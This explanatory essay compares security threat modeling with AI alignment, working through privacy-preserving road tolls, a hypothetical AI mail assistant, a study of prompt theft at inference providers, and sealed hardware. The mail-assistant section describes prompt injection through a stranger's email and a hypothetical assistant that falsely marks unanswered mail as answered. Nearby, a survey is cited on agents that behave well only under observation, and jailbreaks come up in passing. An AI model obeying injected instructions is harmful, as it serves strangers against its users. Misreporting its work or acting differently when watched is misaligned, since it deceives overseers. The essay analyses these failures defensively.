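# Security Threat Modeling and Alignment as Two Ways of Describing AI Harm

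## What threat modeling and alignment each mean

Security threat modeling and AI alignment both describe how an AI system can do harm. Threat modeling comes from computer security and privacy engineering. A threat model lists the people or organizations that might do damage, those the design has to protect, and the ways an attacker could get in. Alignment comes from research on advanced AI. Alignment researchers study the AI model itself, asking what it is trying to do and whether the people it works for intended that.

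Threat modeling and alignment can lead to opposite judgments of the same system. A chatbot may do exactly what its user wants while the company hosting it keeps a readable copy of every conversation. A privacy engineer would call that a design flaw, even though the chatbot would count as aligned under a narrow definition.

### The parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for engineers who write internet standards, describes a threat model as an account of what an attacker can do: what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have, and how much of the system they control. Designers use it to identify the threats that worry them and to put others out of scope, since an attacker with enough determination and resources can defeat almost any system.

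In Rescorla and Korver's threat model for the internet, the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, remove, or alter any packet, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. They assume that the computers at the two ends have not been compromised. They make this assumption because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult when one end is compromised, so it is not evidence that such break-ins are rare.

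For AI systems, it helps to spell out five parts of a threat model. The *adversary* is any party the design must withstand, even one that means no harm. The *protected party* is the person or group whose interests the threat model is meant to defend. *Abilities* are what the adversary knows and can do. The *attack surface* is every point where an adversary can read from the system or influence it. A *trust assumption* is good behavior that the design relies on without enforcing, such as the soundness of the end computers.

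Small differences in an attacker's abilities can change which defenses work. Someone who can only read network traffic can still pick up an unencrypted password and log in with it later. Someone who can send traffic but not read it can forge messages without seeing the replies. Encryption that keeps the first attacker from reading the password may not stop the second from forging messages.

The protected party is easier to overlook. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes security in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. Its examples of assets include the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its training data and the machines it runs on. Most of these belong to the *developer*, the organization that trains the model. A threat model that starts from such assets will protect the developer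 first and may not represent the user at all.

Privacy engineers start from the user, so they consider different adversaries. *Privacy & Online Rights* (Troncoso, 2019), a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, defines a privacy problem by its adversary, the information at stake and the means of protection. The typical adversaries are other users of a service, outside companies that receive the service's data, and the service provider itself. One of the two main goals is to minimize trust, which means relying as little as possible on others behaving well. For example, the protocol behind Signal and WhatsApp keeps messages secret even if someone takes over the messaging server, so users don't have to trust whoever runs it. WhatsApp users still rely on phone numbers being hard to fake, because otherwise an encrypted message may go to the wrong person.

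### The honest but curious adversary

A company that runs a service rarely acts like an outright attacker, but a threat model can still treat it as an adversary. In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown consider an energy supplier whose smart meters send a reading every 15 or 30 minutes, which can reveal what the people in a house are doing. The best-known attacker in protocol analysis, the Dolev-Yao adversary, controls the whole network, which is unrealistic for a supplier with regulators, auditors and a reputation to keep. Paverd and colleagues instead model the supplier as *honest but curious*, meaning a legitimate participant that never departs from the protocol but tries to learn everything it can from the messages it properly receives.

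They write what such an adversary A ends up knowing as the union of three sets:

V_A = Init_A ∪ Recv_A ∪ Ded_A

Init_A is what A knew at the start, Recv_A is the messages it receives, and Ded_A is what it can deduce. Suppose the meters send readings without names, but each household's readings carry a code that only its meter and the supplier know. No single message reveals much, but the supplier can group the messages by code to build a day-by-day record of one home. If it also knew from the start which code belonged to which address, it knows the address too. The supplier can do all this without breaking a rule and without anyone there meaning harm.

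So calling a party an adversary means that the designer has decided not to rely on its good behavior, whether or not that party has done anything wrong. A supplier that begins to forge messages or tap other lines is no longer "honest-but-curious", and a design that withstands an honest-but-curious supplier may fail against one that forges messages.

### Intent alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

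Christiano's definition depends mainly on the word "trying". He compares the AI to a human assistant who is working as hard as possible for H. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or miss a bad side effect and still be aligned. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake while trying to get H what H wanted. Alignment in this sense is about motives, so teaching the assistant more about H makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name *intent alignment* and called a system misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want it to do.

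Christiano defines alignment narrowly because a broader definition would include many more problems, which he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. Inferring the motive from the training objective seems to be a mistake, since people do not go through life trying to maximize reproductive fitness, even though evolution optimized humans for it.

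Christiano separates alignment from the wider "control problem" of how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's. Alignment means avoiding that difference in the first place, so he leaves out methods such as locking the AI in a secure box. A security engineer, by contrast, would start with the box, assume the worst about the AI inside, and work out what it could still reach.

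### Principals and good values

Christiano's H is a single person, but commercial models answer to several parties at once, usually called *principals*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests count even though they give Claude no orders, such as the other side in a negotiation.

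Anthropic lists three kinds of principal, which Claude should trust in roughly this order: Anthropic, the businesses and individuals who build on the model, and the users. A business may limit what Claude does for its customers, but it may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

Once there are several principals, someone has to decide whose wishes count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only the user, and concludes that there must at least be limits on what users can get a system to do to other people. Some of those people are *third parties*, who don't use, run or attack the system but are affected by it. Christiano's definition accounts for them only if H cares about them.

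Building a model with good values is therefore a broader aim than building an intent-aligned one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats intentions, desires and values as different possible targets, and warns that following people's expressed intentions may be inadequate in some situations. Askell and Carlsmith define good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with the practical wisdom to apply them. They rank ethical behavior above helpfulness to principals, and for now they rank not undermining human oversight of AI above both. A model built this way will sometimes refuse requests that a model with only intent alignment toward its user would help with.

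Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned future AI agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones create a substantial risk of catastrophic *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses a working model to cause harm. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but that many current techniques plausibly make misuse more likely. *Safeguards* are the measures developers add to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.

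### Two words with more than one meaning

In privacy engineering, "operator" means the company that runs a service. In Christiano's text it means the person the AI serves, which is nearly the opposite role. Anthropic uses it for a business or individual that builds on its model. From here on, *service operator* means the organization that runs a system and can see or change what passes through it, and *principal* means the party served. One company can be both. For example, a firm that offers a chatbot to its customers gives the model instructions as a principal, and a privacy engineer may list the same firm among the adversaries.

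Alignment researchers also use the term "threat model", but often with a different meaning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines a threat model by the source of the bad outcomes AI development might bring, and distinguishes the dangers of systems that are highly competent at some task from the dangers of systems that are incompetent at it. A threat model of that kind need not include an adversary. Here the term has its security meaning, which is a statement of who might do harm, to whom or what, with which abilities and by which routes.

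### Safety and security on four dimensions

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the safety and security traditions by what each protects, which threats each assumes, how each analyzes them, and how institutions govern them. These two categories are broader than alignment and threat modeling. The paper lists alignment, in the broad sense of conformity with human values, as one safety problem alongside calibration and interpretability. The contrast still mostly applies here because alignment training is the paper's main example of safety work on language models.

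Qi and colleagues say that safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders. This distinction explains an argument about *jailbreaks*, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Critics say that a jailbroken chatbot's advice on building a bomb is naive and impractical, so there is little to worry about. A security researcher can answer that the safeguard was a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a failure regardless of how useful the advice was. Qi and colleagues favor studying the break by itself, to prepare for more powerful models. They conceded in 2024 that the resulting hazards were moderate, but models were much weaker then than they are today.

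Security assumes a deliberate attacker, while safety has mostly dealt with accidents. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, using the example of a message sent over a noisy channel. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect random corruption. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new checksum. To detect deliberate tampering, the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key.

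Intent is a poor test for privacy, though, because the honest but curious supplier is neither malicious nor an outsider. Qi and colleagues themselves name AI service providers as possible adversaries, since providers can read all the logs on their servers. They also acknowledge a gray area of casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

### Worst case and average case

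A numerical example shows the difference in analysis. If one random query in a million triggers a fault, a service that handles a million queries a day will fail once a day on average. The fault will not occur on about 37 percent of days, and a tester who tries 100,000 random queries has roughly a 90 percent chance of missing it.

An attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure with every query. If the developer retrains the model and makes the fault ten times rarer, ordinary users will encounter it about once in ten days, but the attacker will still cause it with every query as long as the trigger works.

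Qi and colleagues connect this to two kinds of optimization. Write θ for the settings that training adjusts and L(θ, x) for the loss, or badness, of the model's response to input x. Work on accidents tries to make the average loss small over the distribution D of ordinary inputs:

min_θ E_{x∼D} [L(θ, x)]

Security work tries to make the largest loss small over the set S of inputs an adversary can send:

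min_θ max_{x∈S} L(θ, x)

If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the fault above scores 0.000001 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

How quickly an attacker gets from the first number to the second depends on their abilities. Random guessing takes a million tries on average, or nearly three years at a thousand tries a day. An attacker who can search cleverly, or who reads the trigger on a forum, may need only an afternoon. Anyone writing a threat model therefore has to specify what the attacker can do.

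Current alignment training belongs to the first kind of optimization. Developers collect a large set of prompts that testers wrote to provoke bad answers, and train the model to give fewer bad answers to them. Attackers regularly get around this training. Qi and colleagues still count it as a success against accidental harm. They also warn about the reverse error, in which people who think only of determined attackers may reject an easy measure that would have prevented many accidents.

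Institutions have often kept safety and security apart. In aviation, one set of rules covers equipment standards and operating procedures, and another covers passenger screening and cockpit doors, with different experts for each. Rules written for one can miss the other. American medical device makers already followed a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. For AI, Qi and colleagues counted words in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. Word counts are a crude measure, but none of the five uses of "security" concerned the security of AI. Liability may also depend on this distinction. In the United States, a company with no guardrails could be liable for harm that its model causes, while a company that followed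 best practice might escape liability if users got past its guardrails.

### A mail assistant, described twice

Imagine a company whose staff use an AI assistant that reads and files incoming mail, drafts replies and can send some of them by itself. An outside firm hosts the assistant.

A security engineer first has to choose whom to protect. If she chooses the staff, her adversaries include strangers, since anyone with an email address can put text in front of the assistant. They also include a nosy colleague with a valid login and the hosting firm, which she treats as honest but curious. If she chose to protect the company instead, the staff would be adversaries too. Strangers can write to the system but can't, at first, read from it, while the hosting firm can read everything. The attack surface includes message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations, and every reply sent before a person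 has looked at it. She might trust the company's own mail server and put stolen laptops out of scope. She then asks whether a stranger's text can make the assistant forward a contract, whether the colleague can get a summary of the boss's mail by requesting one, and what stays in the hosting firm's logs and for how long. She cares little how often any of this happens by chance, because an adversary needs only one route that works.

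An alignment researcher would want to know who the principals are (the employee at the keyboard, the employer, the developer), what each of them wants, and whether the assistant is trying to do it. Say an employee asks the assistant to clear the inbox by Monday, and it deletes a live contract because it mistakes the thread for a finished one. By Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. If training instead rewarded empty inboxes, and the assistant now marks unanswered emails as answered, it is *misaligned*, because it pursues something its principals did not intend. If a manager asks for a list of everyone who has complained about him in private email, an assistant that is intent-aligned with him compiles it. Whether it should is a question about good values, or about which principal comes first.

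Perfect alignment would do nothing about the hosting firm's logs. The letters falsely marked as answered involve no adversary for a security engineer to list, and some security researchers have noticed this gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the usual lists of attack types misclassify alignment failure, because it has no external adversary. The survey classifies it as an "agentic insider threat" and enters "None" for the attacker's position. Such an agent passes its tests and works well under observation, but goes wrong in conditions the tests did not cover. The survey recommends shifting effort from testing before release to monitoring while the agent runs. For the mail assistant, that could mean checking whether the letters marked as answered have replies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that experts in machine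 learning and in security write threat models for agents together, since without both the result is either too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate new threats.

The two descriptions are closest in the case of the stranger's email. Engineers call this attack *prompt injection*, meaning that someone who is not the model's principal has hidden instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information, not as commands. An assistant that obeys them has treated the stranger as a principal, and on Christiano's definition it is hard to say whether that is an honest mistake, like the apples, or a failure to try to do what its actual principal wants. The security engineer does not need to know which it is, because in either case a stranger who has found wording that works can send it again to every inbox in the company.

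## Road tolls without a location record: the service operator as adversary

In October 2009 the European Commission announced an electronic toll service that would replace flat road taxes with charges based on how far drivers went, on which roads and when. Toll systems at the time put a GPS receiver in each car that sent detailed location data to the company running the service. This let the company calculate the bill, but it also gave the company a record of everywhere the car had been.

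*PrETP* (Balasch, Rial and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that produces toll bills without a location record. Carmela Troncoso, one of its designers, later headed the SPRING lab at EPFL in Lausanne and was still using road tolls as her worked example in talks in 2017.

### Deciding where the data goes

In her slides *Privacy-Preserving Systems* (2017), Troncoso divides a toll system into a user domain, which the driver controls (here the box in the car), and a service domain, which covers everything else, such as the toll company's servers. She lists the data the service needs: location to compute the bill, billing data to charge the driver, personal data to send the bill, and payment data to collect the money. In the usual design, the location data goes to the service domain, and the driver has to trust the company with it. But the company only uses the location to calculate the amount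 owed, so it doesn't need the location if the box does the calculation.

Now the company has to worry about the driver, who could switch the box off, fake the GPS signal to simulate a cheaper route, use the wrong prices, or report a false total. An earlier design that Troncoso co-wrote gave the company no way to check for this, which Balasch and colleagues thought jeopardized its use in the real world. Their threat model therefore treats both the company and the driver as adversaries. They chose to detect tampering instead of preventing it, so the box needs no trusted components and can be cheap.

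### Sealed prices

The main tool is a cryptographic *commitment*. *The Phantom Tollbooth* (Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues, 2011) compares it to a sealed envelope that only the sender can open. The recipient can't see the contents, and the sender can't change them after handing the envelope over.

The box cuts each journey into segments (one kilometer each in the prototype) and looks up the price of each by road type and time of day. For every segment it sends the company a scrambled fingerprint of the place and time, plus a commitment c to the price p:

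c = g₀^p · g₁^r (mod n)

Here g₀, g₁ and n are public numbers, and r is a fresh random number that hides the price. Suppose three segments cost 2, 5 and 3, and the random numbers are 11, 4 and 9 (real ones run to 300 digits or more). The company multiplies the three commitments:

c₁ · c₂ · c₃ = g₀^(2+5+3) · g₁^(11+4+9) = g₀^10 · g₁^24 (mod n)

The box reports a bill of 10 and the sum of the random numbers, 24. The company then computes g₀^10 · g₁^24. If the results match, the company has confirmed, without opening any envelopes, that the bill is the true sum of the sealed prices.

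A dishonest driver could still add a fake segment with a price of −8 and cut the bill to 2. To prevent this, each commitment comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that the company signed the hidden price, so the price must be on the official list.

The company learns a little more than the total. It knows the driver's name and probably her home address, and it can work out how far she drove by counting the commitments. If the only prices on the list are 2, 3 and 5, three segments that total 10 must include one at each price. Balasch and colleagues warn that a company could infer routes this way, and suggest letting the box add zero-price dummy segments. With two dummies, the company sees five commitments that total 10, and four combinations of prices would fit.

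Protecting privacy this way also takes fairly little money, data and hardware. The prototype box cost $500 in off-the-shelf parts, and with the shortest keys it sends less than 2 megabytes a month, slightly less than a full GPS log would take. With the longest keys the team tested, 36 ordinary servers could handle a million cars, but the box would need an extra chip to keep up with a car going faster than 57 kilometers an hour.

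### Spot checks

The arithmetic can't show that the box recorded the real journey, so PrETP relies on roadside checks, such as cameras that read license plates. The public authority that levies the toll sends a sighting to the company, and the company asks the box to open the one matching commitment. If a camera photographed the car on the second segment, the box reveals the place and time, which the authority already knew, and the price of 5. If the driver left that segment out, the box has no matching commitment to open.

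Suppose each omitted segment has a 5 percent chance of being caught, independently of the others. The system then catches a driver who omits 40 segments with probability 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent.

That rate requires a lot of cameras. Balasch and colleagues assume that a car covers 1,500 kilometers a month, so checking 5 percent of segments would give the authority about 75 dated sightings of every car each month, which would again amount to a location record. Meiklejohn and colleagues work through a sparser scheme for San Diego County, with 13 unmarked patrol cars on 2,800 miles of road around the clock. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month would meet a patrol between four and five times on average and would have a 99 percent chance of meeting at least one. This works against someone who never pays, but someone who hides only 40 of her 1,000 miles would have about a 17 percent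 chance of getting caught. A heavy fine can make up for that. If every mile costs the same, a fine of 240 one-mile tolls is enough to make hiding those 40 miles cost more than it saves on average.

These figures assume that drivers can't predict the checks. Meiklejohn and colleagues noticed that PrETP tells each driver where a camera photographed her. Drivers already share the locations of speed cameras online. If they pooled this information too, they would soon know which roads had no cameras and could omit any number of segments there with no chance of detection. Milo, the system Meiklejohn and colleagues designed, lets the authority check a fixed number of segments without the driver learning which ones, for at most about two cents of computing per driver per month. Milo can't hide every camera, because a driver accused of cheating has a right to see the photograph.

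### Why an honest company counts as an adversary

Even an honest toll company can suffer a break-in, and one of its employees can look up when a family is away from home. A court can also make the company hand over its data. Popa, Balakrishnan and Blumberg, who proposed the toll design *VPriv* in 2009, point out that civil cases had already used drivers' routes from E-ZPass, an American toll system. The company can also later decide to sell the data. Meiklejohn and colleagues moved the spot checks from the toll company to the government because the company "is a business with incentive to sell this information."

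Each of these harms can happen only if the company has the location record. If it never receives one, the engineer doesn't need to estimate how likely a break-in is or judge the company's managers. Troncoso wants systems in which users' privacy doesn't depend on a central party that can become a single point of failure.

People often call this approach "data minimization", as Troncoso and her co-authors once did. In her 2017 slides, Troncoso calls the phrase a bad metaphor. The toll system still contains all the location data, but the data stays in the car. She describes the goal as minimizing privacy risks and "trust assumptions placed on other entities." In *Trust Driven Strategies for Privacy by Design*, Antignac and Le Métayer make choosing those trust assumptions the main design step. They first ask what kinds of trust the parties will accept, and show that different answers lead to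 different toll systems.

PrETP still assumes that the authority is honest and never invents a sighting. Hoepman and Huitema, as Meiklejohn and colleagues report, observed that a dishonest authority could ask cars about places without a camera, for example to identify a whistleblower. The toll company also supplies the box, and the design allows remote software updates. Whoever writes those updates could presumably make the box send out locations, so the driver still has to trust the company's box, though no longer its servers. Users of AI services that run on sealed hardware similarly have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

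An alignment researcher would find little wrong with the ordinary toll system, because its software computes the right bill, as the driver and the authority both want. Troncoso's method also has a limit. It starts from a well-defined function, so its users can list the data the service needs, but such a list is much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant.

### The data controller as hero or villain

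Data protection law calls an organization that decides how and why to process personal data a *data controller*. Diaz, Tene and Gürses argue in *Hero or Villain* (2013) that the law treats the controller as a trusted steward of people's rights and gives it duties of care and accountability. Researchers who build privacy technologies instead treat the controller as an adversary. They consider any information it receives already compromised, because it is almost impossible to control how someone uses data once they have it.

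Constitutional privacy law, which grew out of distrust of the state, is closer to the engineers' view. Tene illustrates the conflict with the American "third-party doctrine" of the 1970s, under which people largely lose constitutional protection for information they have given to a company. The doctrine makes sense to someone who thinks people worried about surveillance should keep their secrets to themselves, but seems deeply flawed to someone who sees the company as a steward given the data in confidence.

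The two views can approve of the same system. Balasch and colleagues checked PrETP against the European data protection rules of the time and concluded that it fully supported their principles. But a law built on stewardship gives a company little reason to choose such a design if it can collect the routes and promise to look after them. Diaz and colleagues sort privacy technologies by how much they need from the controller. People can encrypt their own email, and volunteers can run an anonymity network such as Tor without a controller. PrETP is one of the technologies that the controller has to install, so drivers get protection from the toll company only if the company chooses to install it or is made to. Diaz and colleagues want regulators to encourage such technologies and perhaps require them in some cases.

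### Harms the toll design leaves open

Gürses and Diaz, in *Two tales of privacy in online social networks* (2013), complain that privacy researchers have split into camps that each solve their own problem. One camp worries about surveillance by states and service providers, and PrETP clearly belongs to it. Another studies "social privacy", or harm that comes through friends, family and employers, as when an employer finds out about a faked sick day. PrETP does encrypt the data in the box in case a mechanic or parking attendant gets at it, but the encryption doesn't stop a husband from learning something about his wife's driving when he opens the monthly statement and sees that her bill has doubled.

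Gürses and Diaz also argue that the two problems are entangled. When Facebook changed its settings and added its News Feed, it made users' information more available regardless of the settings they had chosen. Treating the provider as an adversary would have helped, since a user who encrypts a post for particular friends doesn't rely on Facebook's settings. So I would keep the approach and respond to their criticism by adding more adversaries to the list.

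Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso (2020), in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, criticize their own field, using privacy-preserving road billing as one example. Researchers usually assume that one team builds the whole system and then leaves it unchanged. Real companies rent storage and computing from other firms. Each of those firms is another party that may see data, and even the number of calls to its service can reveal how many customers the company has. Each firm also updates its software on its own schedule, so a privacy analysis can be out of date within weeks.

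PrETP resists this better than most designs because the routes never reach the servers, so a rented server can't leak them. The servers do receive names, totals, distances and opened spot checks. The box's own software will also change over time, and an engineer would have to repeat the analysis after each change. Kostova and colleagues find that existing methods give little help with that.

Murphy and Shrishak (2026) argue more broadly, in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, a report from Maynooth University and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that the usual threat models are too narrow and that some treat powerful platforms and states as trusted parties. One of their examples is Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos for child abuse material, which a government could have used against its political opponents. A longer list of adversaries would have caught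 that problem. The criticism applies only partly to PrETP, which guards against the company but trusts the authority.

Their other example is harder to fix in this way. Google's now-retired Topics system let advertisers target people by broad interests that the Chrome browser derived from their browsing. It reduced the need for tracking cookies, but it still predicted people's behavior and aimed advertising at them. Murphy and Shrishak say one could reasonably call this "privacy washing". They think engineers have reduced privacy to confidentiality and so left out harm to groups, where a decision based on patterns in the data hurts many people without exposing any one of them. Troncoso agrees that privacy is more than confidentiality and also protects free speech and people's ability to make their own decisions.

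Tolls can do this kind of harm too. If an authority set a high rush-hour price on the only road between a poor district and the city center, commuters from the district would have to either pay more to get to work or find jobs elsewhere. PrETP would still collect the toll correctly and keep every driver's route secret.

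## Who can read a chatbot prompt

Few people own a computer that can run a leading AI model, so their prompts go to someone else's machine. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that encryption usually protects a prompt while it crosses the network and while it sits on a disk, but not while the model processes it. During processing, anyone with privileged access to the machine can read the text in its memory.

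Several companies often handle the same prompt. An *inference provider* runs models on its servers for other people to use. A *router* such as OpenRouter takes a customer's request and passes it to one of many inference providers, which may pass it on again. Every company on the route can see the full prompt and answer, but the customer may have an agreement only with the first.

### Two million prompts with fake keys

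From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services to find out who was reading them. Its chief research officer, Moore, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Dragos sells security services, including incident response and staged attacks on its customers' systems, so it profits when companies worry about break-ins.

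Each prompt contained bait that security engineers call *canary credentials*. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes them as real login keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, along with web links that no legitimate system would use. Dragos put each key in only one prompt and recorded the model, router and privacy setting used with it. The keys are far too long to guess, so anyone who tried to log in with one must have had the prompt or a copy of it.

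When someone uses a key, it identifies the prompt but doesn't always show which company on the route leaked it. Dragos therefore added an image link to each request, so that any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. It also sent slightly broken requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, so the nested messages show the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

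### Break-ins, resellers and a link opened in Beijing

Attackers were stealing prompts from three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest theft, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request, during a few short windows in late October, and the attacker took every key. The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, since nobody has confirmed the cause.

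The attackers tested some keys within hours. They then searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add users of their own so they could get back in. Keys that Dragos had sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. Real customers were using these providers at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those customers' requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

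Other leaks needed no break-in. On one online marketplace for AI computing, requests go to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices and logged the prompts they received. Dragos traced people who read the prompts to what looked like home internet connections. One person in France, using a Mac, manually entered passwords from two prompts to try to take over a server. A seller who only read the logs would fit the description of an "honest but curious" adversary, but someone who tries the passwords is an ordinary attacker. Dragos also found a router that was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, so sellers there may have logged prompts from people who had never heard of it. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

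The third finding concerns a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name. The lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including prompts sent through American companies that resell those models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy. KBY Technologies concludes that the full prompt was stored, but a stored list of links would explain the message equally well.

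According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some. MiniMax says it recorded only links and IP addresses. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has deleted the recorded links and switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed. Links alone can still do damage, because many shared documents are open to anyone who has the link.

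### Zero data retention

Many prompts in the study had a setting called *zero data retention* (ZDR), which means that the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing the request. In a threat model, ZDR is a trust assumption because the customer usually cannot check it.

At two of the three breached providers, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). The Chinese lab's systems opened links in about two-thirds of the requests marked either ZDR or "no data collection". "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. A provider could keep its privacy promise and still lose prompts to someone who copies them on arrival.

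ZDR does help against later theft. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarizes an incident at the provider Together AI, where an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token for a private data store. Thieves used the token to download saved samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, and searched them for passwords. They couldn't have downloaded the samples if Together hadn't kept them. The company has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

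OpenRouter responded to the study on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers, notified all customers who might be affected, and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). It withdrew the status from some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter said the tests showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to continue testing, and providers must pass validation before an endpoint regains ZDR status.

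As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into, and neither company has said whether these are the same providers.

### What the fake keys could not detect

The method is good at detecting thieves. If someone stole 200 keys and each key had an independent one in fifty chance of being tried, Dragos would still have about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one login. But it would not detect an employee who read prompts out of curiosity or a company that stored them to train its next model, because neither would log in with a key. The study can therefore prove that particular prompts leaked, but it can't rule out leaks at any provider or estimate how many prompts leak overall.

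An opened link is also weaker evidence than a used key, because security scanners and search tools can open links automatically without anyone reading the prompt. Large American providers opened links too. Cornelißen reports that one of them fetched a secret link more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. That suggests the provider had stored the link since then, but doesn't show what else it kept.

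Outsiders can't fully recheck the study while Dragos, which has services to sell, withholds the names. But three providers, Together AI, Phala and Novita, have published their own incident notices, so the case doesn't depend on Dragos alone. Phala says an attacker could read requests to one of its models for about 18 days, until 8 November. Novita says a routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's service instead of its own, and that third parties may have read or stored those requests.

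### A mathematician's prompts

Fake passwords don't help someone who worries that a developer is learning from their ideas. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, and he questioned whether his prompts to OpenAI's coding tool had helped OpenAI.

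OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster sent to the coding tool in the two months before the result could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). This would be true if OpenAI collected the model's training data before Buckmaster sent those prompts. Two teams working on the same problem can also arrive at similar methods independently. However, Kerner wrote on 16 September that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model. The two reports could both be accurate if the denial covers only those two months and the doubt concerns older prompts.

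Buckmaster can't settle the question himself because OpenAI holds the records he would need, which show what went into the model's training data and which employees opened his prompts. Other users can't see those records either, so they can't confirm his account or OpenAI's. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove its innocence, because it would have to show outsiders its logs and convince them that nothing was missing.

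Large companies can protect themselves by not sending the data. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, an option a mathematician working alone may not have.

### Why a better model would not have helped

Some of the requests stolen in October never reached a model, so alignment could not have protected them. When a model did answer, a model with good values might have warned the user not to paste passwords into a chat, but by then every company that handled the request on its way to the model would already have had the password.

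The same is true of Buckmaster's prompts, where the risk comes from who else holds a copy. The coding tool could have done what he wanted throughout, and he would still have had to rely on OpenAI's word about what happened to the text afterward.

An AI's behavior did matter in the leak at Together, because a more careful coding agent would not have published the token. But nothing suggests the agent was trying to do anything except its job. Christiano would probably call the leak a mistake by an aligned assistant.

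### Sealed hardware

The most developed way to keep a provider from reading prompts is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates, even from the people who run the machine. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a prompt travels through such a system. In outline:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its software, together with a short fingerprint of the finished program.
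2. When the protected machine starts, the chip measures the program that is actually running and signs a certificate with the result. Engineers call this step *attestation*.
3. The user's app compares the certificate with the published fingerprint. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can open it.
4. Inside the machine, one program decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model. The answer goes back encrypted with a key from the user.
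5. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

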